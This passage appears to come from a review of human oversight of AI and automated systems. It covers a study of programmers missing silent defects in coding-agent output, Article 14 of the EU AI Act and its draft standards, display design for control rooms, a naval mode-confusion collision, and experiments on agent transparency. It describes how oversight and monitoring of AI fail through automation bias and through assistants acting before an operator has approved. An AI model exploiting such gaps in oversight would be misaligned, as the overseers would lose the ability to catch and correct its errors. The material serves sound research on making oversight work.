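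Self-rated thoroughness was somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones, though mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent a larger share of that time not typing. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements were unreliable. The typing result suggests that monitoring overseers by counting their clicks could mislead, since the people who caught the defect may have been reading.

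Most participants did check the code. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks they did something beyond the compulsory checks:

- In 40 tasks, they examined a risk related to the requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they resolved it, and they resolved two more by other routes.

In five tasks, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. The largest loss came earlier, when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without naming a particular risk. A display listing the requirements that the checks had not covered might help with this, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test one.

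As far as the data show, the improvement in the second round came from better checks. Participants did extra checking about as often as before, but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks instead of 31%. The paper does not report how often they wrongly changed or rejected correct code, so d' cannot be calculated without that false-alarm rate. Some of the gain could come from greater suspicion. One participant who had failed a task in the first round began to suspect "a trap in the questions".

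Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Taken at face value, a single correct task removed the warning effect of the visible failure.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this finding suggestive, which seems right. The 11 tasks came from only six people, for whom the silent defect was always the last task of the round. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the main test only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The paper also reports an overall catch rate of 40% after a visible failure (14 of 35), while the catches in the two groups add up to 13. One more catch in the smaller group would have doubled its rate.

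The overall catch rate of 39% is also hard to apply elsewhere, because it depended heavily on the defect. Participants caught the ignored refunds in 9 of 12 tasks, but only 1 of 12 noticed code that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and some participants considered them low-stakes, which may have made participants careless. But two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than most programmers would expect at work, which may have made participants more alert.

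### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The requirement applies to an ordinary coding agent only if the agent serves a high-risk purpose, so the programmers' experiment illustrates the problem but falls outside the requirement.

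The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It explicitly mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools". Providers must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system), or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Article then lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not prescribe tests, but each ability has a plausible one:

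| What overseers must be able to do | A measure that could test it | What the measure could miss |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Ask operators to predict which new cases it will get wrong; plant faults and record d' and the share caught in time | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Give similar groups the same cases with wrong advice or with none, and compare their errors | Growing reliance after months of good advice |
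| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Ask what particular outputs mean; use freeze probes in a simulator | Whether people act on what they have understood |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Measure appropriate reliance, including whether the final answers are right | Pressure at work not to override |
| (e) Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Time drills from the start of a fault to the safe state; count needless stops | Emergencies unlike the drills |

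Ability (b) is unusual among the five because the Article requires only awareness of automation bias. An operator could explain the bias correctly in a questionnaire and still accept the next wrong answer. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the checks were incomplete, but many still treated a pass as good enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers, and discuss how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. That division matters because the deployer usually decides how many cases an operator must review in an hour, which the provider cannot change through the interface.

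An inspector can easily confirm that a system has the controls for (d) and (e), but establishing that people will use them well is harder. A stop button that halts a robot on a crossing while another vehicle is approaching does not bring the robot to a safe state.

The Article sets no minimum hit rate or maximum time to detection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such a requirement, and weighs simple checklists against empirical tests of whether oversight works. A checklist is cheap and the same for everyone, but a screen that only shows "waiting" could pass it. Testing with real operators costs much more, and the results may not hold at a hospital with different staff.

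Gaube and colleagues offer a documentation template that could make such tests more specific. An organisation records the task, the AI system and the people using it, then states who the overseers are, which signals they receive, how they decide and what they can do. It fills in the template separately for real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance over time, and oversight of compliance. Each kind of oversight would need its own test. A radiologist reading scans could be tested with planted errors, but testing a safety officer who watches for drift would require weeks of simulated results in which accuracy slowly falls. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

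When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Signal detection theory can measure what the second reviewer adds. Suppose each reviewer refuses to confirm 80% of false matches and 10% of true ones. If they judge independently, a false match gets through only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time, compared with 20% for one reviewer. But either can block a true match, so the share of true matches blocked rises from 10% to 19%. Together they have a d' of about 2.63, compared with 2.12 for one reviewer. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always goes along with it, the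 pair is no more accurate than the first reviewer alone, though the railway station or casino using the system still pays for both.

### Application dates and draft standards

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed this, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

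Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new units of the same model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An old interface could therefore remain in use for years in a private company.

Under the amendment, Article 14 does not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The warehouse operator should end up with comparable protection, but the exact wording will come from that law.

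Harmonised standards are meant to supply the practical detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as technical specifications that help providers demonstrate compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover oversight together with logging and transparency. The Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) still described the draft that way when it published interim guidance in December 2025. By May 2026, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and human oversight had its own section, Part 3. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for Part 3, that part contains requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector.

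DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August, and the public enquiry in Germany ends on 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. "Disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition" each have a clause, as do independence mechanisms for people who review biometric matches.

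The draft also distinguishes awareness of automation bias from testing for it. This distinction could be the most important part of the document if the final text requires providers to measure how operators respond to wrong outputs. A questionnaire about bias would be much cheaper, so providers will have a reason to prefer it.

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers all types of organisation guidance on human control and monitoring. Germany's public enquiry on the draft ended in February 2026. The European work on quality management is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July.

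To speed up the AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some drafts to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then address the enquiry comments in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, an expert who pointed out in September that its test for automation bias was too weak would not see it fixed until the second edition.

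## Showing the state, mode and limits of the controlled process

Before operators can judge an AI system's decisions, they have to know the state of whatever it controls, such as a chemical plant, a railway or a power grid. The designer's choice of which variables to show on a status display, and how to draw them, affects which faults operators can see.

### How accurately people read a display

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ways of drawing a number by how accurately people can read it back:

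1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

People read bars accurately when the bars start from the same baseline, because they can compare where the bars end. A map that shades each region by its value uses the least accurate method.

Cleveland and McGill tested parts of this ranking. In one experiment, 51 people estimated what percentage one marked part of a bar chart was of another. Their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they had to compare lengths as when they could compare positions. In another experiment, errors were about twice as large with pie charts as with bar charts. People with technical training did no better than people without it, so experienced engineers probably can't make up for a poor choice of chart.

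Drawing a frame around each bar, with the top of the frame marking the process's limit, makes the bars easier to compare. Suppose two power lines carry 90% and 93% of the current they can safely take. The bars differ in length by about 3%, which is hard to see, but the empty spaces above them take up 10% and 7% of the frame's height, a difference of 30%. By Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing, so the gaps are easier to tell apart than the bars.

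In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated the original experiments with online workers and found that the ranking largely held. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) accepts this result, although its subtitle calls for an end to such studies.

Operators also need to notice things quickly, and the ranking for that is different. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 105 people four tasks with simple marks on a blank background. When the marks appeared for only a tenth of a second, people were best at spotting an odd one out by its area. But they read values from area badly, and the curve fitted to their answers implies that they would judge a square with a quarter of the maximum area to be about 56% of it. They read length accurately but were only moderately good at using it to spot an odd one out. The evidence on noticing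 is fairly limited because each person did only a few trials. Lee and colleagues also warn that area's advantage may partly reflect how they drew the marks.

A designer might therefore use aligned bars for values that operators compare, and a larger symbol for something they must notice. Using one symbol for both is risky, because when the area of a mark varied as well as its tilt, people's estimates of the tilt were little better than guesses. An arrow on a grid map could be very hard to read if its angle shows one variable and its size shows another.

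### Changes outside the operator's attention

Even a well-drawn value is no use if nobody notices that it has changed, a failure psychologists call change blindness. A sudden change normally creates a flicker that draws the eye, but a person who is blinking or looking at another screen at that moment won't see it. To notice the change, they must then compare the screen with their memory of it, and people remember little of what they weren't attending to.

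In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered copy, separated by a brief blank. People often needed many alternations to find a large change that was obvious without the blank. Control rooms create similar conditions. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe people supervising a grid on dozens of screens, so most changes happen on a screen that a given operator is not looking at.

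People can also miss something they look at directly if they are searching for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

A display can keep a change visible after it has happened, for example with a trend line or a faint mark at the previous value. An operator who looks back after 30 seconds can then compare the old and new values on the screen. Alarms can also signal a change, but only if someone anticipated it and set an alarm for it.

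### Drawing the constraints

Often the most important fact about a process is a relation between several readings, which no single gauge shows. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, observe that older control-room interfaces, such as those in nuclear plants, typically contained all the necessary data, but designers had not arranged it so that operators could see the constraints that mattered for control. Operators can't see these constraints by looking at the plant either, because the properties that matter for the goals of such systems are invisible to the unaided eye, as Vicente and Rasmussen note in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*.

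Vicente and Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, in which the screen shows the constraints of the work. The designer begins with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the process at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues explain the levels in *Ecological interface design* (2017). The table applies them to DURESS, a simulation in which two sets of pumps and valves feed two heated water tanks.

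| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keep the tanks at 40°C and 20°C and meet the demand for water |
| Abstract function | The laws that govern it | Conservation of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | Processes and flows | Water flow and heating |
| Physical function | Components and what they do | Pumps, valves and heaters |
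| Physical form | Location, shape and condition | The layout of tanks and pipes |

Each level of the hierarchy shows why the items below it are there and how the system achieves what is above it. An operator who sees a tank cooling can look down the hierarchy to its energy supply, then to the heater.

Next, the designer writes down the relations that hold while the process is working. In DURESS, the volume of water in a tank should change at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow. The designer then checks that sensors can supply these variables and looks for a shape that makes the relation visible. The DURESS display shows inflow as a bar at the top of a tank diagram and outflow as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the water level should stay the same. If the outflow is larger, the line slopes and the level should fall.

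If the line is vertical but the level is falling, the readings contradict each other, so water may be leaking from the tank. The operator can see this without having practised for a leak. The same drawing could help with Bainbridge's problem of automatic control hiding a fault. If a controller keeps a leaking tank full by opening a valve, the level looks normal, but the inflow bar stays longer than the outflow bar.

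The method also draws on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little conscious thought, such as adjusting a valve to keep a marker on target. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar sign and applies a known response. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from how the process works, which is slow but may be the only option when a fault is new. An ecological display is meant to support all three by letting the operator steer by the marker, learn what a sloping line usually means, and use the mass balance to reason about an unexpected fault.

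The approach is harder to apply where people are part of the process. Morar, Baber and colleagues used it in *What You See Is What You Do* to design a display for road-traffic control. Their hierarchy runs from managing the road network, through aims such as short journeys and low risk, down to cameras and signs. They turned it into eight screen regions, including a map, traffic forecasts and a panel showing how far drivers are complying. Drivers can ignore a sign, so a gap between predicted and actual traffic is weaker evidence of a fault than a gap in a water balance.

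### The DURESS experiment

In *Memory recall in a process control system*, Vicente (1992) tested whether drawing the constraints helps people diagnose faults. One display showed 16 physical variables, such as valve settings, volumes and temperatures. The other added 18 functional variables, including flows and the mass and energy balances. Twelve graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering and 12 people who had never enrolled in science or engineering used both displays.

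In each trial, participants watched the process for 25 to 30 seconds without controlling it. The screen then went blank, and they estimated the final value of all 34 variables and answered questions about what had happened. Half of the sequences were realistic, and some of these contained a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. The other half combined readings at random and broke the laws of physics.

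Participants diagnosed the sequences better with the fuller display. Eleven of the 12 engineers identified the exact type of event better with it, and the twelfth did equally well with both displays. Of the other 12 participants, seven did better with it, four did worse and one did the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may need some knowledge of physics to benefit from a display that shows it, though Vicente's two statistical analyses gave conflicting results on whether the engineers gained more.

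The random sequences were physically impossible, yet with the simpler display, the values people remembered from them fitted the laws of physics about as well as those they remembered from realistic sequences. With the fuller display, the values people remembered from the random sequences fitted those laws less well, as they should have. An operator with the simpler display might therefore remember a process as obeying the laws of physics when it was not.

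People remembered the valve and pump settings less accurately with the fuller display, which gave them 34 variables to watch instead of 16. That display both added information and arranged it differently, so the experiment cannot show how much the drawing itself contributed.

*Designing for Adaptation* reports that studies comparing the two kinds of interface in unfamiliar situations have consistently favoured ecological ones. It also explains that faults are hard to compare when participants run the simulation themselves, because the simulation may be in different states for two participants when a valve fails, and a third may not be using that valve.

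### Faulty sensors and the cost of the analysis

An ecological display depends on sensors, which can fail. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015) presents the argument that operators may mistake a convincing picture for the process itself, and the counterargument that a wrong reading will often break one of the relations on the screen, which gives the operator a chance to notice it. The operator still has to work out the cause, because a broken flow meter can look much like a leak.

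In the studies that Borst and colleagues review, ecological displays generally did well at this. In one by Reising and Sanderson, people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display when the simulated plant had a full set of sensors. Burns (2000) found that people detected sensor failures fastest with a display that did little to integrate the data, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. A designer may have to decide whether fast detection or fast diagnosis matters more.

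Borst and colleagues then tested a display for judging automated advice in air traffic control. When a controller selects an aircraft, a ring shows the headings and speeds the aircraft could fly. Triangles within the ring mark the combinations that would bring it too close to other aircraft. The aircraft positions on the screen come from radar, but the triangles are based on positions that the aircraft broadcast, which can be wrong by up to 7.5 nautical miles. An error can shift a triangle and open a gap that looks safe but leads to a conflict.

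Sixteen participants supervised the automation in a simulator. When the display explicitly showed which triangle belonged to which aircraft, they were significantly better at detecting and diagnosing faults in complex traffic. Bijsterbosch reports that they also took longer to respond to advice, apparently because they were checking it. But the explicit links seem to have encouraged them to take over from the automation whether or not there was a fault. Taking over is safe enough if they have time to do the work well, but in heavier traffic it could remove the reason for having the automation.

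The analysis also takes a lot of work, because the designer has to understand the purposes and physics of the whole domain before drawing anything. Van Paassen and colleagues found that pilots and controllers plan over seconds, minutes and hours at once, and that each time span needs different variables. Most of their displays covered only one time span. Because instruments and training are standardised, a new aviation display must at first sit beside the old ones, which gives the operator more to look at. Companies began using ecological displays in process control in the mid-1990s, but the experiments described here all took place in simulators, so they cannot show how well operators would use the displays after years of routine work.

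### Mode confusion and the USS John S. McCain

A system's mode can change the effect of the same button or lever, so a picture of the process does not necessarily show what the controls will do. Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts on a wrong belief about the mode. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks that adaptive cruise control is on may wait for the car to brake by itself. These errors are hard to notice because a mode change may have no visible effect until someone needs the control, and even harder when a colleague or the software made the change.

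The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) describes how control moved between stations without the crew recognising it.

One sailor at the helm had been handling both the steering and the throttles. In busy waters, the captain ordered a second sailor to take the throttles at the neighbouring station, the lee helm. Events then moved quickly:

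1. While the crew were transferring the throttles, they unintentionally transferred the steering to the lee helm too.
2. The helmsman could no longer steer and reported a loss of steering. The steering gear still worked, but it now responded to the other station.
3. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course. After the transfer, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left.
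4. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The two throttles were no longer linked, and the lee helmsman at first slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept pushing, which tightened the turn.
5. As the crew tried to regain control, the steering moved to an emergency station at the stern, then to the helm, then back to the stern. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the ships collided.

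The steering system was in a backup manual mode that let crew at one station take control without crew at another agreeing to release it. The NTSB concluded that this mode contributed to the accident, and that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. With a pair of physical levers, the lee helmsman could have felt that the throttles were at different settings. But the NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures, problems that a better screen would not have fixed.

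At the helm, a broken rudder and a rudder under someone else's control feel the same, much as a blocked robot and a lost robot both appear as "waiting". A large label beside the helm naming the station in control might have helped, particularly if it stayed highlighted after each transfer until the helmsman acknowledged it. Requiring both stations to confirm a transfer would prevent most accidental transfers, but it could also stop the crew at the stern from taking over if the bridge were on fire. Designers may therefore have to allow emergency takeovers without consent and signal them conspicuously at every station.

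### A switching proposal on the power grid

AI assistants in control rooms need displays that show the limits of the process and the assistant's own mode. Marot and colleagues at the French grid operator RTE describe how operators prevent overloads by switching connections between lines to reroute power, changing the output of power stations, or slightly limiting consumption. The operators mostly look for solutions by hand and check them in a simulator.

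Suppose it is 17:00, and line A will reach 104% of its limit at 18:00. An AI assistant proposes opening switch N4. One possible screen shows a message that this will remove the overload on line A, with buttons to accept or reject the proposal. To see the other effects of opening N4, the operator has to run a separate simulation.

A second screen compares the proposal with alternatives. The figures are invented and show loading as a percentage of each line's limit:

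| Option | Line A after the action | Highest loading by 21:00 | Highest loading if one more line fails | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 104% | 109% (line A) | 128% (line A) | None |
| Open N4 (proposed) | 88% | 97% (line C) | 118% (line C) | Minutes |
| Open E2 | 93% | 95% (line A) | 99% (line A) | Minutes |
| Raise output at a power station | 91% | 94% (line A) | 97% (line A) | Two hours |

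The proposal relieves line A the most, but it moves power onto line C. If another line then failed, line C would be overloaded by 18%. Grid operators normally try to stay within limits after any single failure, so opening E2 looks better. The power station would leave the most spare capacity, but it would respond an hour too late.

Framed bars would make the comparison quicker. The forecast loadings of 97% and 95% produce bars of almost the same length, but the gaps below the limit are 3 and 5 percentage points. A map with coloured lines would show where the heavy loads are but would make them hard to compare.

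The second screen can still mislead. Power lines can carry less on a hot, still evening than on a cool, windy one. If the software calculated line C's limit for cool weather and the evening turns out hot, the true loading will be higher than the screen shows. The operator could catch this if the screen showed when the software calculated the limit and what weather it assumed.

GridOptions, a tool of this general kind, is already in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It gives evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to draw on the operators' expertise and reduce both overreliance and underreliance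 on the tool. If one model generates all the options, though, they may contain the same mistakes, so operators should also be able to enter their own option and see it in the same table.

Morar and colleagues' road-traffic display gives operators another way to object to the automation, which controls ramp metering (limiting how fast cars join a main road). Operators can press "explain" to ask about a setting or "challenge" to question it, and can then change it. The paper presents a design and plans for experiments, so it doesn't show whether operators challenge the right decisions.

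Railway dispatchers need a different display from power grid operators. Opening a switch on a power grid can change the flow on many lines at once, so a list of the most heavily loaded lines is useful. Rerouting a train mainly affects trains that need the same track, so a time-distance graph suits a dispatcher better. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that Swiss Federal Railways already has a control system with live monitoring and routing options, and that German Railways has an automatic dispatching assistant.

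Marot and colleagues think operators can't keep supervising everything across dozens of screens. They propose a single interface that shows prioritised tasks with only the relevant information and recommendations. This should reduce the number of changes that happen out of sight. But if the assistant overlooks line C, its software may also leave it off the screen. A fixed overview of every line near its limit, chosen without the assistant, would give the operator a chance to notice the line.

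The same overview should show whether the assistant only proposes switching actions or carries them out unless someone objects. Suppose the day shift allows it to act after five minutes without a veto, but the night operator believes it still waits for approval. The operator sees the N4 proposal, decides to look at line C first, and is still checking when the assistant opens the switch.

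## Showing what an AI system is doing, why, and what it will do next

The night operator in the last example did not know that the assistant was about to act. A notice that N4 would open at 17:05 would have prevented the surprise. But to decide whether to object, the operator would also need to know why the assistant chose N4 and what it predicted would happen on line C.

Researchers call this kind of openness transparency, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. A remote-controlled robot arm is transparent in the first sense if its operator forgets that it is there. Oversight needs the second sense, in which the interface shows the machine's workings so that the operator can judge them.

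### Three levels of agent transparency

The best-known model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an AI agent should show its operator. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are, and how uncertain the prediction is.

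Suppose a coastguard operator supervises a planner that assigns drones. A kayaker is missing, and the planner proposes sending drone 3, although drone 1 is closer. One screen could show all three levels (the details are invented):

| Level | What the screen shows | What the operator might know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Search the north shore with drone 3; keep drone 1 at base | A witness has just seen the kayak off the south shore |
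| 2. Reasoning | Drone 1 is closer but has no heat camera | A technician fitted one this morning |
| 3. Projected outcomes | Drone 3 arrives in 12 minutes and lands with 15% battery, or 5% in stronger wind; forecast from 09:00 | The wind has strengthened since 09:00 |

Each level exposes a different mistake. An operator who saw only level 1 could notice that the shore was wrong but would have no reason to ask about the camera.

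Much of this can go on the map instead of in text. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a drone's icon is larger the sooner it can reach the target, and fainter the less suitable its equipment is. Drone 1, the nearest, would appear large but faint, so the operator could see at a glance why the planner had not chosen it. In another design, a row of blocks represents the fuel, and the blocks a plan would use turn red if they go below the reserve.

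Unlike Endsley's levels of awareness, the levels of transparency do not depend on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Showing only those would be risky in the kayak example, because the error about the camera appears only at level 2.

Chen and colleagues also say that more transparency should not always increase an operator's trust. If the extra information shows that the planner is unreliable, the operator should trust it less.

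### The multi-vehicle planning experiment

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that researchers most often cite for the model. College students each played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planner recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice, and the student picked one. Every student did eight missions on each of three versions of the screen.

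The first version showed only the basic plan. The second added the reasons for the plan, such as a vehicle's speed or how well its sensors covered the area, in a text box and a chart with wedges of different sizes. The third added predictions and the planner's uncertainties, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. The students received some of this information in messages before each mission, so they could know something the planner had not used.

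*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the main results. The percentages for the basic screen are calculated from the increases it reports. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages.

| Screen | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | d' | Right choices overall |
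|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | 68% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | 80% |
| With reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | 86% |

Always accepting plan A would have been right in 63% of missions, and students using the basic screen did only slightly better. Seeing the reasons helped them both accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the third screen helped almost only with rejecting bad ones. Their d' rose, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

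Workload and response time did not increase, which was surprising because both had increased in earlier studies. The students trusted the planner's decisions more with the fullest screen than with the basic one, even though the planner was wrong equally often with both. They may have trusted it more because the fullest screen showed what the planner did not know. A more worrying explanation is that a fuller screen makes the planner look more competent.

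The experiment favoured transparency in some ways. As Bhaskara notes, the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Operators of real systems can't count on accurate supporting information. The planner also failed often enough to give students good reason to check it, although each student saw only three bad plans per screen.

The third screen added predictions and uncertainty together, so Stowers and colleagues separated them in a follow-up with a slightly different interface. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), performance was again best with the most information and workload did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. Bhaskara adds that the screen with uncertainty got the lowest usability ratings, although the early report did not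 indicate whether that difference was statistically significant.

### What other studies found

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed experiment that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, from 2000 to the start of 2021. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. Just over half were military, eight used Chen's model, and the rest covered areas such as driving, aviation and nuclear power.

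With greater transparency, people tended to perform better and have better situation awareness, without extra workload, when they were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising agents that they could direct. The review did not extend this conclusion to people who could only monitor agents. Results also varied with the task, the kind of agent, and how well designers had integrated the new information into the main display. The review recorded whether each measure improved, stayed the same or got worse, but did not pool effect sizes, so designers can't use it to estimate how much improvement to expect.

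Most of these experiments used simplified tasks, but professionals have taken part in some. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from a system that steers ships clear of collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

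Later work on unmanned vehicles has been less encouraging about catching errors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions with a planner that was right 75% of the time. On half the missions, the screen showed little more than how the planner weighted each factor. On the other half, it also showed bar graphs of how the planner had scored each vehicle, with symbols above the bars for the conditions it had included, such as rain.

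With the graphs, students accepted more of the good advice, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the bad advice. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d', still rose, though they also became more inclined to agree with the planner.

Two earlier experiments by the same research group had found a similar bias. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, people with the more transparent display rejected less of the bad advice. The graphs tested in 2024 suit an organisation that wants faster decisions and less needless rejection of good advice, but they did not help operators stop bad plans.

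### When information helps and when it persuades

These results make more sense if the value of information depends on whether the operator can check it against something else. Mercado's students had just read messages about the commander's intentions, so when the screen listed the planner's reasons, they could check whether those reasons fitted the messages.

Students in the 2024 experiment could also have caught the errors, but it was harder. If the planner had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the map still showed the rain, but the graph had no symbol for it. The student had 25 seconds to notice the missing symbol, while a green border marked the vehicle that the planner rated higher. People can easily read such a graph as a justification instead of checking it for omissions.

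The planner's reliability probably mattered too. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found that transparency helped people reject bad advice from a less reliable planner but not from a more reliable one. This fits Norman's warning about automation that nearly always works.

A series of experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy, shows that one extra piece of information can worsen people's performance. In the first experiment, one group saw only the agent's recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and accepted fewer recommendations that they should have rejected. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report, for example one hour, and performed about as well as the group that saw no reason.

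Showing the age of a report gave participants something to interpret but did not help them decide, because they had no good way to tell whether fog reported an hour ago would still be there. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer helped overall. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when the reasons were on the screen.

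Information about a system's general accuracy has a similar weakness, because it doesn't tell users what to look for in the case in front of them. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) in which more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms. Most had help from software that marked suspicious areas and was right in 33%, 66% or 83% of cases. Telling people how accurate the software was made them worse at distinguishing scans with cancer from scans without it. With the two less accurate versions, it also led to more false alarms.

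A designer could therefore ask which error each item on a display would reveal, and where the operator would learn the fact that contradicts it. In the kayak example, "no heat camera" passes this test because the operator may have talked to the technician, but it will not help an operator who never does. "Best of 14 plans considered" fails because nobody at the desk can check it, although it makes the proposal look more thorough.

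### Always visible or available on demand

One could argue from Mercado's results that an interface should always show all three levels. Operators who have no reason to doubt a proposal will not open a panel that explains it, so they will miss the information behind the button when a wrong proposal looks plausible. Chen and colleagues point out that a drill-down menu also adds to workload, because the operator must remember its values once it closes.

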